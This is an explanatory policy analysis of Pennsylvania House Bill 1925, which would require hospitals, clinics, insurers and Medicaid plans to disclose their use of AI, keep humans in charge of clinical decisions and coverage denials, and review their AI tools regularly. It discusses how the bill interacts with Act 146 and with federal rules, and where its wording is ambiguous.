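# Pennsylvania House Bill 1925 and the regulation of AI in health care

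## What is House Bill 1925, and what law already applied?

House Bill 1925 is a proposed Pennsylvania law that would set rules for AI used by hospitals and clinics in treating patients and by health insurers in deciding what to pay for. Both groups would have to disclose that they use AI, leave the decision to a human, and file a yearly statement that they follow the rules. Rep. Arvind Venkat, a Democrat from Allegheny County and an emergency physician, introduced the bill in October 2025 with four lead co-sponsors, one of them a Republican. The House passed it on September 30, 2026, and it went to a Senate committee on October 14. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *PA HB1925*, showed no later action as of early November. The two-year session ended in mid-November, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State lawmakers end session with projected $6 billion-plus deficit* (2026). A Pennsylvania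 bill lapses if it has not passed both chambers by the end of a session, so supporters would have to reintroduce this one in 2027.

Pennsylvania gives each version of a bill a printer's number. The House passed number 3963, but the definitions and duties described below come from the previous version, number 3349, in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1925* (2026). A House committee approved that version in May 2026, and the House amended it once more before its final vote, so some wording may differ.

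### Treating patients and paying for treatment

The bill covers two different uses of AI in health care. In the first, a hospital runs software that flags a possible tumor on a scan, or warns from a patient's vital signs that they may be developing an infection, and a doctor decides how to respond. The committee text calls that decision "clinical decision making" and defines it as a health care provider's professional judgment about a patient's care and treatment. It applies the rules to "facilities," which include hospitals, surgical centers, nursing homes, laboratories, drug treatment centers and most doctors' offices.

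In the second use, a doctor has already decided that the patient needs the scan, and software helps the insurer decide whether to pay for it. An error at this stage usually delays or prevents treatment, or leaves the patient to pay for it, whereas an error in the hospital can lead to the wrong treatment. A doctor can also explain a diagnosis in person, while the insurer sends its decision by letter.

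### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Insurers call this checking "utilization review." Pennsylvania defines the term in Act 146 of 2022, which rewrote part of the state's insurance code (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *2022 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, 2022). The definition covers any formal technique for deciding coverage by judging whether a service is medically necessary, appropriate, effective or efficient. The review can happen while a patient is in the hospital or after treatment, when the bill comes in. When it happens before treatment and the provider has to ask for approval, it is called "prior authorization." House Bill 1925 uses the act's definition, which therefore determines how broadly its rules for insurers would apply.

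Under Act 146, a prior authorization request moves roughly like this:

1. The provider checks whether the service needs approval at all. Insurers have to post a list online. Emergency care never needs it.
2. The provider sends the request, normally through the insurer's web portal, with supporting records. If something is missing, the insurer has to name it specifically enough for the provider to supply it.
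3. The insurer confirms that the patient has coverage. It then compares the request with its medical policy (the written standard for when it covers that service), with the patient's own medical information, and with any scientific evidence the provider sent.
4. The insurer approves or denies. It has up to 72 hours for an urgent service that has not yet begun and 15 days for most other services. Drug requests move faster: 24 hours if urgent, otherwise two business days and never more than 72 hours. The private plans that run Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) have two business days from the time they hold all the information they reasonably need.
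5. After a denial on clinical grounds, the provider can ask for a "peer-to-peer" conversation with a qualified reviewer who has the authority to reverse it.
6. If the denial stands, the patient can appeal, first to the insurer itself and then to an independent outside reviewer.

Much of the work in the second and third steps is reading records and matching them against written criteria, which AI software does quickly and cheaply. The dispute is over the fourth step, and over how much of the decision the software has in effect already made by the time a person sees the file.

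Insurers defend prior authorization. When Act 146 was on its way to the governor, Sam Marshall, president of the Insurance Federation of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that prior authorization helps patients get good, affordable care and that questions of medical necessity are better resolved beforehand (*Bill to simplify medical insurance in Pennsylvania heads to Gov. Wolf's desk*). His argument has some merit, since a patient who learns of a denial after surgery owes money for it. But it supports reviewing medical necessity early, and doesn't settle who or what should do the review.

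Outside review catches some wrong denials. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department runs the process for insurers' members at no charge, under state standards that took effect in January 2024. Patients can use it after they finish the insurer's internal appeal. *A new state process helps overturn denied health care claims* (2025), from the state's hospital association, HAP, relayed the first results, in which 259 people had won reversals by January 2025. An error rate cannot be calculated from this figure without the number of denials that insurers issued. The figure also does not show whether software had a part in any of the 259 cases.

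### Which department oversees whom

In Pennsylvania, the Department of Health oversees hospitals and other facilities, and the Insurance Department licenses insurers. The Department of Human Services runs CHIP and Medicaid, which the state calls Medical Assistance, and contracts with private managed care plans to deliver much of that coverage. House Bill 1925 would keep this division. Facilities, insurers, and managed care plans would file their compliance statements with their own departments, and each department would write and enforce the rules for its group.

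Act 146 moved the supervision of utilization review from the Department of Health to the Insurance Department, for Medicaid and CHIP plans as well as for insurers. So when a Medicaid patient takes a denial to outside review, the Insurance Department assigns the reviewer, even though Human Services holds the contract with the plan. The bill would make Human Services responsible for the AI used in a process that the Insurance Department already supervises. To deal with this overlap, the committee text requires the departments to consult one another when they write regulations.

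A large group of patients falls mostly outside these rules. Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, through plans governed by the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. The committee text would let these plans opt in but would not require them to.

### What Act 146 already requires of a denial

Act 146 is the strongest existing limit on what an insurer's software may do, although it contains no rule about AI. An insurer or a Medicaid or CHIP plan may deny a prior authorization request on clinical grounds only after a licensed health care provider has reviewed it. The reviewer must have training or experience in the same or a similar specialty or consult someone who does. The consultant's pay may not depend on the outcome.

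Pennsylvania's Insurance Commissioner interprets this as requiring a human being, and the wording supports that interpretation. Software holds no medical license, and another section of the act allows only a licensed physician to conduct a utilization review that results in a denial of payment, with exceptions for psychologists and dentists working in their own fields. That section also covers reviews during and after treatment, so the human requirement extends beyond prior authorization. Under this interpretation, an insurer that let a program issue clinical denials without human review would already be breaking Pennsylvania law.

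Act 146 only partly settles what counts as a review. The insurer's decision has to take account of all relevant medical information about the patient, the written decision has to give a clinical rationale, and nobody may pay reviewers in a way that rewards approvals or denials. But the act sets no minimum effort, and it does not address a reviewer who starts from a machine's recommendation. A physician who opens a file, sees that the software suggests a denial, reads the summary it wrote and signs has arguably reviewed the request. House Bill 1925 would address this case by requiring the reviewer to look at the individual clinical records, document having done so, and reach a judgment independent of the AI's output.

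Act 146 also lets insurers automate some decisions. Its rule about reviewers does not cover "administrative denials," which are refusals because the patient lacks coverage, the paperwork is incomplete or the provider broke one of the insurer's procedural rules. It does not cover approvals either, and few people would want it to, since a fast automatic approval harms no patient. The act does not require insurers to tell anyone that they use AI.

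### Guidance and federal rules

The Insurance Department has addressed AI directly, but only through guidance. Its Notice 2024-04, issued in April 2024, adopts a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, approved in December 2023. The bulletin states that insurance law applies to a decision no matter what tool the insurer used to reach it. Regulators expect insurers to have a written program for governing AI, make senior people accountable for it, test for errors and unfair discrimination, and check the companies that supply the software. The bulletin also warns insurers that examiners may ask to see all of this.

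A notice of this kind explains how a regulator interprets existing law. It creates no new offense and gives patients no right to be told anything. Because it covers all types of insurers, from auto to life, it offers little guidance on how reviewers should assess and sign decisions on doctors' requests for coverage. It does not apply to hospitals or clinics.

Federal law does regulate hospitals on one subject, discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital and many insurers. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services added a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools," which include paper flowcharts as well as AI models. Since May 2025 organizations under the rule have had to make reasonable efforts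 to find out which of their tools use protected characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left the rest of the duty on decision tools in place.

The federal rule matters for Venkat's bill because bias was one of the main reasons the sponsors gave for it. In an October 2025 press release from Pennsylvania House Democrats, *State lawmakers introduce bipartisan legislation to regulate the use of artificial intelligence*, Venkat pointed to evidence that AI in health care can reinforce discrimination. The bill as introduced would have required facilities and insurers to attest, with evidence, that their AI did not discriminate unlawfully. The federal rule already covers much of this,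 but it does not require hospitals to send a regulator anything to show that they comply. It also applies only to discrimination, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone does not breach it.

The other federal law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, which controls how providers and insurers use and share patients' records. It limits what a hospital may give an AI company, for example, and lets patients obtain copies of their own records. It sets no standards for the quality of AI tools.

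### The gap Venkat saw

Venkat gives two reasons for a new law. Pennsylvania has no statute specific to AI in health care, so patients depend on laws that legislators wrote for other problems. Officials mostly enforce those laws only after someone complains, and patients cannot complain about a tool they do not know is in use. The Chestnut Hill Local's *PA moves on AI use in healthcare*, an October 2026 report on the House vote, likewise says that consumers have no legal right to know whether AI plays a part in their care. It describes a retiree in Hummelstown who suspected, but could not confirm, that AI was behind changes to a prescription and repeated deliveries of medical supplies he had never ordered. His suspicion is weak evidence that AI was at fault, but it illustrates Venkat's concern, because under current law he has no obvious way to find out.

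Some patients complain without knowing whether AI was involved. Officials from the state attorney general's office said they hear from people who worry that AI denied their claims with no human consideration, according to Philly Daily's *AI regulation bill gets notes in Pennsylvania*.

The same office has partly answered Venkat by reading HIPAA as already giving patients some right to know. The best support for that view is probably the right of patients to see their own records, including records that a provider or insurer used to make decisions about them. If an AI tool's output is in the file and somebody relied on it, a patient who asks for the file may well be entitled to see it. HIPAA also requires a notice of privacy practices, but that notice describes broad purposes such as treatment and payment, and a hospital can write a complete one without naming any software. Patients must therefore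 rely mainly on the right to see records, which helps only those who think to ask. House Bill 1925 would require the hospital or insurer to tell patients about its use of AI without being asked.

The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry's *MEMO to Full House Oppose HB 1925* (2026), a June 2026 letter to House members, argued that the bill would add disclosure, reporting and record-keeping duties for sectors "already heavily regulated under existing state and federal law," duplicating compliance work and raising costs. The Chamber's objection has merit for insurers. Act 146 already requires a licensed reviewer for every clinical denial, and Notice 2024-04 already calls for insurers to govern their AI in writing, so the bill would mostly add disclosure and stricter rules on what the reviewer must do. The objection is much weaker for hospitals and clinics. Act 146's reviewer rules bind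 only those who decide coverage, the notice binds only insurers, and the federal rule covers only discrimination. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool today has no specific duty to explain it to patients or to report regularly to the Department of Health on how well it works.

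## What would hospitals and clinics have to do?

Pennsylvania hospitals already use AI, and in a large hospital system even a low error rate can affect many patients. For example, if a system's software analyzed 200,000 imaging studies a year and made an error in 1% of them, it would make errors in 2,000 studies a year.

Hospitals also use AI for paperwork. *House Committee Hearing Focuses on AI in Health Care*, the hospital association HAP's account of a hearing on the bill, describes AI as particularly useful for cutting administrative work and giving caregivers more time with patients. The bill applies most of its duties to AI that informs medical decisions and exempts most paperwork uses.

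The Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text would put the duties in a new chapter of Title 35, the state's health and safety code. The House later adopted an amendment by a vote of 203-0, according to LegiScan. The version that passed still includes disclosure to patients, compliance statements and protection for providers who contradict an AI's recommendation, according to the Chestnut Hill Local.

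### Which tools and places the rules cover

The bill's definition of AI closely follows one that Congress adopted in 2020. It covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people set. It also expressly includes generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. An alarm that predicts infection, a program that marks tumors and a chatbot would all qualify.

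The duties apply to "artificial intelligence models or systems," which the bill defines loosely. A model is "a conceptual or mathematical representation of abstracted phenomena," with no mention of learning, data or even computers. A formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test fits that description. A system is a working AI application together with its technical infrastructure and the "personnel in the workflow." If the system includes the nurses who receive the alarms, a hospital reviewing it has to check whether nurses respond to them, as well as whether the software is accurate.

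Most of the duties apply only when a facility uses AI for clinical decision making, which the bill ties to a provider's professional judgment. This wording fits software that advises a doctor better than software that replaces one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. A clinic could argue that no provider exercises judgment there, so the duties don't apply. They probably do, because the bill counts a licensed facility as a provider, and a clinic that acts on the result is making a judgment about the patient's care. But since the bill is meant to keep people in charge of medical decisions, it should say explicitly whether the duties cover software that gives results without a doctor's review.

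An office counts as a facility if a state-licensed provider owns it or works for it, so the definition includes the offices of dentists, physical therapists and psychologists as well as doctors. There is no minimum size, so a dentist working alone who uses software to find cavities on X-rays would need written policies and a governance structure, just as a large hospital system would.

Pharmacies and medical-supply companies are not on the list, so the Hummelstown retiree who suspected AI of changing his prescription might learn nothing under the bill if one of them ran the software. But the list begins with "including," so a regulator could argue that it also covers similar businesses. Ambulance crews are more clearly excluded, because the definition of a health care provider leaves out people who give emergency care for a licensed ambulance agency. A paramedic's judgment is therefore not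 clinical decision making under the bill.

### What the exemptions leave out

The chapter does not apply to "validated, static decision-support tools," administrative or scheduling tools, scribe applications or clinical calculators. A scribe application listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. A clinical calculator uses a fixed formula to work out a number, such as a dose by body weight. This exemption partly fixes the loose definition of a model by excluding the kidney formula, which the definition would otherwise cover.

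The bill defines neither "validated" nor "static," and the scope of the exemption depends on both. "Static" could cover only tools that follow fixed rules written by people, such as a flowchart for chest pain, or it could cover any tool that stays the same while in use, even one trained on a million scans. The FDA noted in 2019 that the AI devices it had cleared up to then were typically "locked," meaning that the same input always gives the same result and the tool does not change with use. If "static" means "locked," a hospital could exempt much of its image-reading software, which is the clearest example of what the chapter seems designed to regulate.

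Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting statutes favor the narrow reading. They direct courts to give effect to every provision where possible and to presume that legislators did not intend an unreasonable result. But the broad reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and a hospital that adopted it would not be acting in bad faith.

Under the broad reading, someone also has to decide when a tool stops being static. A tool that retrains itself each week on new patients is clearly not static. A vendor that releases a new version twice a year might argue that each version is static until the next replaces it. The hospital would then presumably have to validate every version to keep the exemption. The FDA now authorizes some devices together with a plan for specified future updates, which can then be made without a new application. A hospital can also lower the threshold at which a tool raises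 an alarm without updating the software, and this may change what doctors see as much as an update would. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question even when the model hasn't changed.

The chapter requires facilities to review and revise their AI at least quarterly, but it may not cover a tool that nobody revises, since that tool is static. Static tools still need checking because they can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins treating a different mix of patients, even if their software hasn't changed. The Department of Health could settle much of this by regulation, for instance by limiting the exemption to tools whose rules a clinician can read and check. It would also need to state who validates the tools and whether a vendor's tests at another hospital are enough.

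"Scheduling" raises a similar problem. Some imaging software moves urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A hospital might call that scheduling, but it is hard to separate from decisions about care because the order depends on what the software detects in the image. If the software misses a bleed, the patient may wait longer for a radiologist to look at the scan. Software that only finds an open appointment is much easier to classify as scheduling.

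### What patients would learn

A facility that uses or will use AI for clinical decision making would have to tell its patients in plain language, on its website and in "all related written communications." Rep. Jason Ortitay, a Washington County Republican who supported the bill, told the House that patients "will be told" when AI helps make decisions about their care, The Chestnut Hill Local reported.

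Facilities might not have to tell patients much. The chapter does not require them to name the tool, explain what it did or report how often it is wrong. It also does not require consent to the use of AI or give patients a right to refuse it. A sentence such as "our clinicians use artificial intelligence to help make decisions about care," posted online and repeated in letters, might be enough. The bill leaves the "nature and frequency" of disclosure to the Department of Health, which could require more. The department would also have to decide which communications are "related." A letter reporting the result of an AI-assisted scan surely is, but an invoice for the scan might not be.

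A separate rule covers written or spoken messages, including automated phone calls, that AI generates for patients about their clinical information. These messages must include a clear and conspicuous disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human provider or another suitable employee. The rule does not apply to purely administrative messages, such as appointment reminders and billing notices, or to messages that a human health care provider has individually read, reviewed and approved. The reviewer must be someone the state licenses, certifies or otherwise regulates to provide care, such as a nurse, so a receptionist's approval would not be enough.

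The wording of this exception is slightly ambiguous. It lifts the "disclosure requirements" for approved messages, but a strict reader could say that the instructions for reaching a human are not a disclosure and must stay. Including them takes almost no effort, so a cautious hospital would keep them in every message.

### Who decides, and what counts as harm

Under the bill, AI "must not supersede" a human provider's clinical decision making. A hospital could not, for example, let software cancel a doctor's order because the software predicts that the patient will not benefit. This wording protects a decision that a person has made, but it is less explicit about requiring a person to make one in every case. It also does not require clinicians to record that they considered the case independently, as the bill would require of an insurer's reviewer.

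A facility also may not penalize a provider "solely" for exercising independent judgment that differs from the AI's output. If a doctor dismisses an infection warning and the patient gets worse, the hospital may still ask whether the doctor examined the patient properly, and may discipline the doctor for careless treatment but not for the disagreement itself. Carelessness and disagreement can be hard to separate in practice, and the word "solely" leaves room for a hospital to count ignored alerts as one factor among several in a performance review. The protection binds only the facility, so a patient's lawyer could still try to use the dismissed warning as evidence in a malpractice suit.

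On discrimination, the bill mostly relies on existing law. Neither the AI nor its training data may discriminate against patients, directly or indirectly, "in violation of Federal or State law." The federal rule on decision-support tools requires only reasonable efforts, but the bill has no such qualifier, so a hospital that tried hard and failed would have less of a defense. Hospitals may also struggle to check the training data, because vendors often do not share it. They can still test a program on their own patients to find out, for example, whether a skin-cancer program trained mostly on pictures of light skin performs worse on dark skin. Discrimination law would determine whether the difference is unlawful.

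A related clause would require facilities to apply AI fairly and equitably, in line with any applicable regulations or guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Federal guidance is usually not binding, but this clause would give it legal force in Pennsylvania. The state duty could then change whenever a federal administration issued new guidance or withdrew old guidance.

The most difficult requirement is that AI models and systems "must not create foreseeable, material risks of harm to the patient." Taken literally, it would rule out almost any useful diagnostic tool. Suppose a hospital knows from testing that a program finds 95 of every 100 brain bleeds and misses about five. A missed bleed can kill, so the harm is both foreseeable and material. Yet if radiologists working alone miss ten, the program may make patients safer, especially when radiologists also read every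 scan themselves. The clause does not provide for comparing the risks with those of care without AI or weighing them against the benefits, and it has no qualifier such as "unreasonable."

Treatments with known risks are somewhat easier to reconcile with the clause. Blood thinners prevent strokes but sometimes cause serious bleeding. If AI recommends one and a doctor prescribes it after discussing that danger with the patient, the sensible reading is that the risk comes from the drug rather than the AI. The AI would add a risk if it misread the patient's kidney function and suggested too high a dose. By the same logic, the clause should cover only the danger that a tool adds to ordinary care. A court could read it that way under the presumption against unreasonable outcomes, but it would be safer for the legislature to add a few words saying so. Facilities have a practical reason to want those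 words, because they would have to attest in their yearly compliance statement that they meet this clause along with the others.

### Reviewing the tools and using patients' data

A facility would have to review and revise the "performance, use and outcomes" of its AI at least quarterly, to maximize accuracy and reliability. Requiring revisions every quarter is odd, since a tool that works well may need no change and a hospital usually cannot alter a vendor's software. Legislators most likely meant that facilities should review their AI every quarter and fix any problems they find, for example by retraining staff, changing an alarm threshold or dropping the product.

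Quarterly review suits a large hospital system better than a small clinic. In the imagined system with 200,000 imaging studies a year, an average quarter would bring 50,000 studies and 2,500 flagged findings, enough to measure the software's performance. A rural hospital might see ten brain bleeds in the same period. Even if its software catches 90 percent of bleeds on average, it would miss two or more in about 26 percent of quarters by chance, so one bad quarter would reveal little about its accuracy. Some outcomes also take longer than three months to appear. For example, a radiologist may recommend another scan in six months or a year to see whether a spot on the lung is growing. Small facilities could get more from quarterly review by adding up results over several years or pooling them with other facilities, neither of which the bill forbids.

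A facility may not use patients' data beyond the AI's "intended and stated purpose" unless the patient has agreed, another federal or state law authorizes the use, or the data is "de-identified or aggregated" and used for research or to develop and improve AI. The exception for other laws is wide, because HIPAA already lets hospitals use records without specific consent for treatment, payment and many of their own operations. The rule therefore adds fairly little to federal privacy law. A vendor could still improve its product with a hospital's scans once the hospital had removed the details that identify patients. HIPAA has a standard for removing those details, but the bill does not define "aggregated." The word covers a table of totals, but someone might also use it for a large pool of individual records. HIPAA would still protect those records if they identified patients.

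Finally, each facility using AI for clinical decision making would need policies for adopting, using and monitoring it, a governance structure, and a "reasonable process" to check that it meets the duties above. These requirements would apply even if the facility bought the software from a vendor. The bill does not prescribe a committee, a job title or a budget. In a hospital system, the structure might be a board of doctors, nurses, data specialists and lawyers that approves each tool before use. For a dentist working alone, it might reasonably be a short written policy and a scheduled review.

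### One patient, three tools

Suppose software marks a small spot on a patient's lung CT scan as possible cancer. Unless the software is exempt as a static tool, nearly every duty in the chapter applies. The hospital has to disclose the AI on its website and in letters about the scan. If the radiologist decides that the spot is an old scar, that reading stands, and the hospital may not punish the radiologist merely for departing from the software. The tool goes through quarterly review and falls under the hospital's governance policies. The vendor cannot train its next product on a scan that identifies the patient unless she consents or another law allows it. Under the broad reading of "static," the chapter would impose none of these duties on a hospital using a validated, locked program.

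Next she sees a lung specialist, and a scribe application listens and drafts the visit note. The chapter exempts scribe applications, so the hospital need not disclose this one or review it quarterly. She will probably hear about it anyway, because Pennsylvania's wiretap law generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. The exemption carries some risk, because if the draft leaves out a past blood clot and the specialist doesn't notice, the next doctor may choose a treatment based on an incomplete note. If the same product also suggests a diagnosis or proposes a biopsy, the hospital would be using it for clinical decision making, and the exemption should not cover that use. The duties that applied to the scan software should apply instead, although the bill does not address products that do both jobs.

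A few days later, AI drafts a message explaining her results. If the hospital sends it automatically, the message needs the disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. If the specialist reads, reviews and approves it first, it needs no disclaimer. The approved message may still have to mention AI, because the exception covers only who wrote it. The hospital has a separate duty to disclose in related written communications that AI helped assess the scan, and a message about the results is one of these. The tool that wrote the message would face few other controls. Quarterly review, the limits on patient data and the harm clause apply only when AI is used in clinical decision making, and a program that only explains a result a doctor has already reached arguably plays no part in that. If an automatic message wrongly told her that the spot was harmless, her main protection under the chapter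 would be the disclaimer and the instructions for reaching a human.

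## What would health insurers and Medicaid plans have to do?

House Bill 1925 has one chapter for health insurers and a nearly identical one for the private plans that run Medicaid and CHIP. Both let software read a request for coverage, compare it with written criteria and recommend an answer. An approval needs no human review, but before an insurer or plan denies a request, a health care provider has to examine the patient's records and reach an independent judgment.

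The bill's text requires human review of an insurer's decision only when the decision goes against the patient. The version that the House passed still requires that review before an insurer ends someone's benefits, according to The Chestnut Hill Local. News coverage could suggest a broader requirement, since Recamara (2025), in *Pennsylvania bill seeks safeguards on AI use in insurance and healthcare*, reported that the bill aimed to keep human oversight central to decision-making.

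### Which coverage the rules reach

The insurer chapter in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text covers individual and group policies that pay for health care. It excludes Medicare supplement policies, military TRICARE coverage, long-term care and disability insurance, workers' compensation, and the medical payments in auto and homeowner's policies. It also excludes accident-only and specified-disease policies, and indemnity policies, which typically pay a set amount regardless of the bill.

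The committee added dental and vision coverage that uses a provider network to the bill, but the addition may not work as intended. Act 146, in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *2022 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2022), excludes dental-only and vision-only policies. House Bill 1925 borrows that act's definitions of "utilization review" and "covered person," and both depend on what the act counts as a health insurance policy. A dental insurer could therefore argue that it has no covered persons and performs no utilization review. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the committee's addition with no effect. The legislature could remove the doubt by defining both terms in the bill itself.

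The Medicaid and CHIP chapter covers managed care plans, including those that provide mental health and addiction treatment under agreements between the state and counties. It does not cover the part of Medicaid in which the state pays providers directly.

Both chapters apply to utilization review, which covers requests for scans and operations. Under Act 146, it also covers discharge planning and step therapy, in which a patient must try one drug before the insurer will pay for another. The rules would therefore apply to software that recommends ending a nursing home stay or refusing to let a patient skip the first drug.

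The insurer and Medicaid chapters exempt only AI used for administrative, scheduling or other purposes "not pertaining to" a decision to deny, reduce or terminate benefits. Unlike the hospital chapter, they do not exempt "validated, static" tools, so an insurer could not avoid the rules by using a program that never changes.

### What the software must consider

The AI must evaluate the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances that the requesting provider describes, and other relevant information in the patient's record. The circumstances need not be medical. For example, if a doctor explains that a patient recovering from a broken hip lives alone on a third floor, software that recommends how many days of nursing home care to cover would have to evaluate that.

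The bill as introduced would have required the AI to base its determination on this information. The committee's version uses "evaluate," a fairly weak verb, since software can evaluate a fact and then give it almost no weight. That wording does fit better with the idea that a person makes the determination.

Taken literally, the rule also causes problems for simple tools, such as a program an insurer uses only to pull a blood-test result out of a scanned fax. The program does not evaluate the patient's history, yet the rule applies whenever an insurer uses AI in reviewing a case. The bill's definition of an AI system could solve this because it includes the personnel in the workflow. If a nurse reads the rest of the file, the system as a whole has arguably evaluated the patient's history. But an insurer could use the same definition to excuse software that ignores most of the record and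 still recommends a denial, by arguing that a human reviewer will read the record later. The Insurance Department and the Department of Human Services would need to rule out that interpretation.

The AI also must not "produce an output solely based on a group data set." A complete ban on group data would be unworkable, because programs that learn from data usually learn from groups of past patients, and insurers' written criteria rest on research that studied groups. It is hard to decide, though, what "solely" excludes.

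Suppose a program has the records of 1,000 people in their late seventies who broke a hip and spent an average of 17 days in a nursing home. If the program recommends 17 days for every such patient, the number comes entirely from the group. The insurer could still argue that the program used the patient's age and injury to choose the group. On that reading, almost any program complies, because almost any program uses some fact about the patient.

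Under a stricter reading, the program would have to be able to give different answers for two people in the same group who need different amounts of care. This reading fits the rule's purpose better. The duty to evaluate individual circumstances also supports this reading, since a program that never receives the information that a patient lives alone breaches that duty whatever "solely" means. That duty would probably protect patients more than the ban on relying solely on group data.

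The AI must not supersede the decision making of the provider who conducts the review. Most of the remaining duties match those for hospitals, including quarterly review, limits on the use of patients' data and written policies. However, the hospital chapter's ban on unlawful discrimination covers training data as well as the AI, while the ban in these chapters covers only the AI. The ban on "foreseeable, material risks of harm" is at least as hard to apply here as in a hospital, because software that recommends denials will foreseeably get some of them wrong, and a wrong denial can delay urgent treatment. An insurer would presumably argue that human review makes the risk acceptably small, but that defense is not in the clause.

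### An MRI request, approved and denied

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI of a patient's lower back. The insurer's medical policy covers the scan after six weeks of physical therapy, or immediately if the patient has a warning sign such as new weakness in a leg.

If the records show eight weeks of therapy, the software can match the therapist's notes to the policy and recommend approval. The insurer can then approve the scan within seconds, without anyone reading the file. Automatic approval shortens processing times, which PAMED, the state's medical society, lists among the hurdles that slow patients' care.

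The text does not settle whether the chapter applies to software that can only approve requests. An insurer might argue that the purpose of such software does not pertain to denials, so the insurer would not have to disclose it, review it quarterly or check it for bias. But the software also determines which requests go to a human reviewer, and only those can be denied. Suppose it approves 90% of requests from one group of patients and 70% from another, and reviewers deny half of the rest. The denial rates would be 5% and 15%, although the software never recommended a denial. The better reading is that sorting requests in this way pertains to the decision to deny.

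Now suppose the patient has had only three weeks of therapy and the software recommends a denial, having missed a sentence in the doctor's notes about weakness in the left leg that began that week. Before the insurer can issue the denial, a provider working on its behalf must review the patient's clinical records and other relevant information, document that review, and use it to reach a judgment independent of the software's recommendation. A reviewer who reads the notes should find the weakness and approve the scan, and the insurer may not penalize the reviewer solely for approving it.

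If the reviewer misses the sentence too, the insurer can deny the request, and the doctor and patient can challenge the denial under Act 146. The bill's reviewer rules also apply to the insurer's internal appeal, because they cover "upholding" a denial as well as issuing one. For a patient on Medicaid, Act 146 already requires that appeal to go to at least three people who took no part in the original denial.

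An insurer or plan would have to tell all its members and network providers, in plain language, that it uses AI in utilization review, and post the information online. The bill does not require it to say which decisions involved AI, so a patient might not learn that software had recommended a denial. As with hospitals, regulators could ask for more.

The bill also gives reviewers no extra time, so Act 146's deadlines would still apply.

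### Answers between yes and no

Partial approvals are harder to classify. If a doctor requests 12 physical therapy visits and the software approves six, the insurer has approved six visits and refused six. The reviewer rules cover decisions to "deny, reduce or terminate" benefits, and Act 146 likewise treats refusing part of a requested benefit as a decision against the patient. An insurer should therefore have a provider review the case before it approves only six visits.

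Software could instead send the doctor a request for more records. Because such a request is not a denial, the bill does not require a human to review it, even if the patient gives up while waiting. Act 146 provides some protection because it forbids insurers from taking unreasonably long to identify the missing information.

House Bill 1925 does not repeat Act 146's exception for administrative denials, such as refusals for lack of coverage or missing paperwork. Taken literally, it would require a provider to study the clinical records of someone whose policy ended last month. Insurers would probably be right to reply that the reviewer rules bind only providers who take part in utilization review, and that checking whether someone has coverage is not utilization review. But under that reading, software could reject a request for missing paperwork without a person checking whether anything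 was missing.

### Who reviews a denial, and under what pressure

The reviewer rules apply to "a health care provider who participates in utilization review" for the insurer or plan. They do not require that provider to be a physician, or clearly require the person who reads the records to make the decision. A nurse might read the records and write a summary, and a physician might sign the denial after reading only the summary. Act 146 requires a physician to make most denials, and House Bill 1925 requires a judgment based on the review of the records. Together they suggest that the physician must look at the records too, but the bill should say so explicitly.

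Taken literally, the rules also cover decisions made without AI, such as a denial that a doctor reached with a paper checklist. A court might read them more narrowly because the chapter is about AI. The broad reading has a practical advantage, though, because nobody would have to prove that AI influenced a denial before the rules applied.

The bill protects a reviewer from penalties for overturning or refusing to issue an AI-generated denial, but not for denying a request that the software would have approved. The hospital chapter is broader and protects any clinical judgment that differs from the AI's output. The narrower rule for insurers is reasonable, because an insurer that saves money by denying a claim has less reason to punish a reviewer for denying one.

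Because of the word "solely", an insurer could still discipline a reviewer for working slowly. If overturning a denial takes 20 minutes and confirming one takes two, a reviewer with an hourly case target has a reason to confirm. Act 146 might help because it bans indirect pay incentives, and a bonus for speed could count as an indirect incentive to deny. The target would be harder to challenge if the insurer enforced it with warnings instead of pay.

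Insurers and plans can also hire outside companies to conduct reviews. The reviewer rules would apply to those companies' reviewers, because they cover anyone who takes part in utilization review on the insurer's behalf. But the ban on penalties would bind only the insurer or plan, even though the outside company could be the one to fire a reviewer. The bill partly closes this gap by requiring an insurer that uses a vendor's AI products or services for utilization review to have internal processes to ensure compliance with the reviewer rules. A careful insurer would therefore write the ban into its contract.

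### How a reviewer could show independent judgment

A reviewer must document the review of the records, but the bill does not separately require the reviewer to document the judgment that follows or explain why they agree with the software's recommendation. An insurer might try to comply with a checkbox beside the words "I have reviewed the clinical records."

Better evidence would be a log from the insurer's computer system showing which documents the reviewer opened, or a note in which the reviewer cites facts that the software's summary left out. Neither is conclusive, because a reviewer can open a document without reading it and AI can draft a detailed note as easily as a short one. The strongest evidence would probably be a conclusion that the reviewer recorded before seeing the software's recommendation. The bill allows this but does not require it.

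A reviewer can also depend on AI without following its recommendation. Suppose a reviewer reads a two-page AI summary of a patient's 400-page file. The bill requires independence from the AI's "recommendations," which might not include a summary. But it also requires a review of "individual clinical records," and a summary does not replace those. The sensible reading is that the reviewer may use the summary to find the important pages but must then read them. The bill does not specify how much of the file the reviewer must read.

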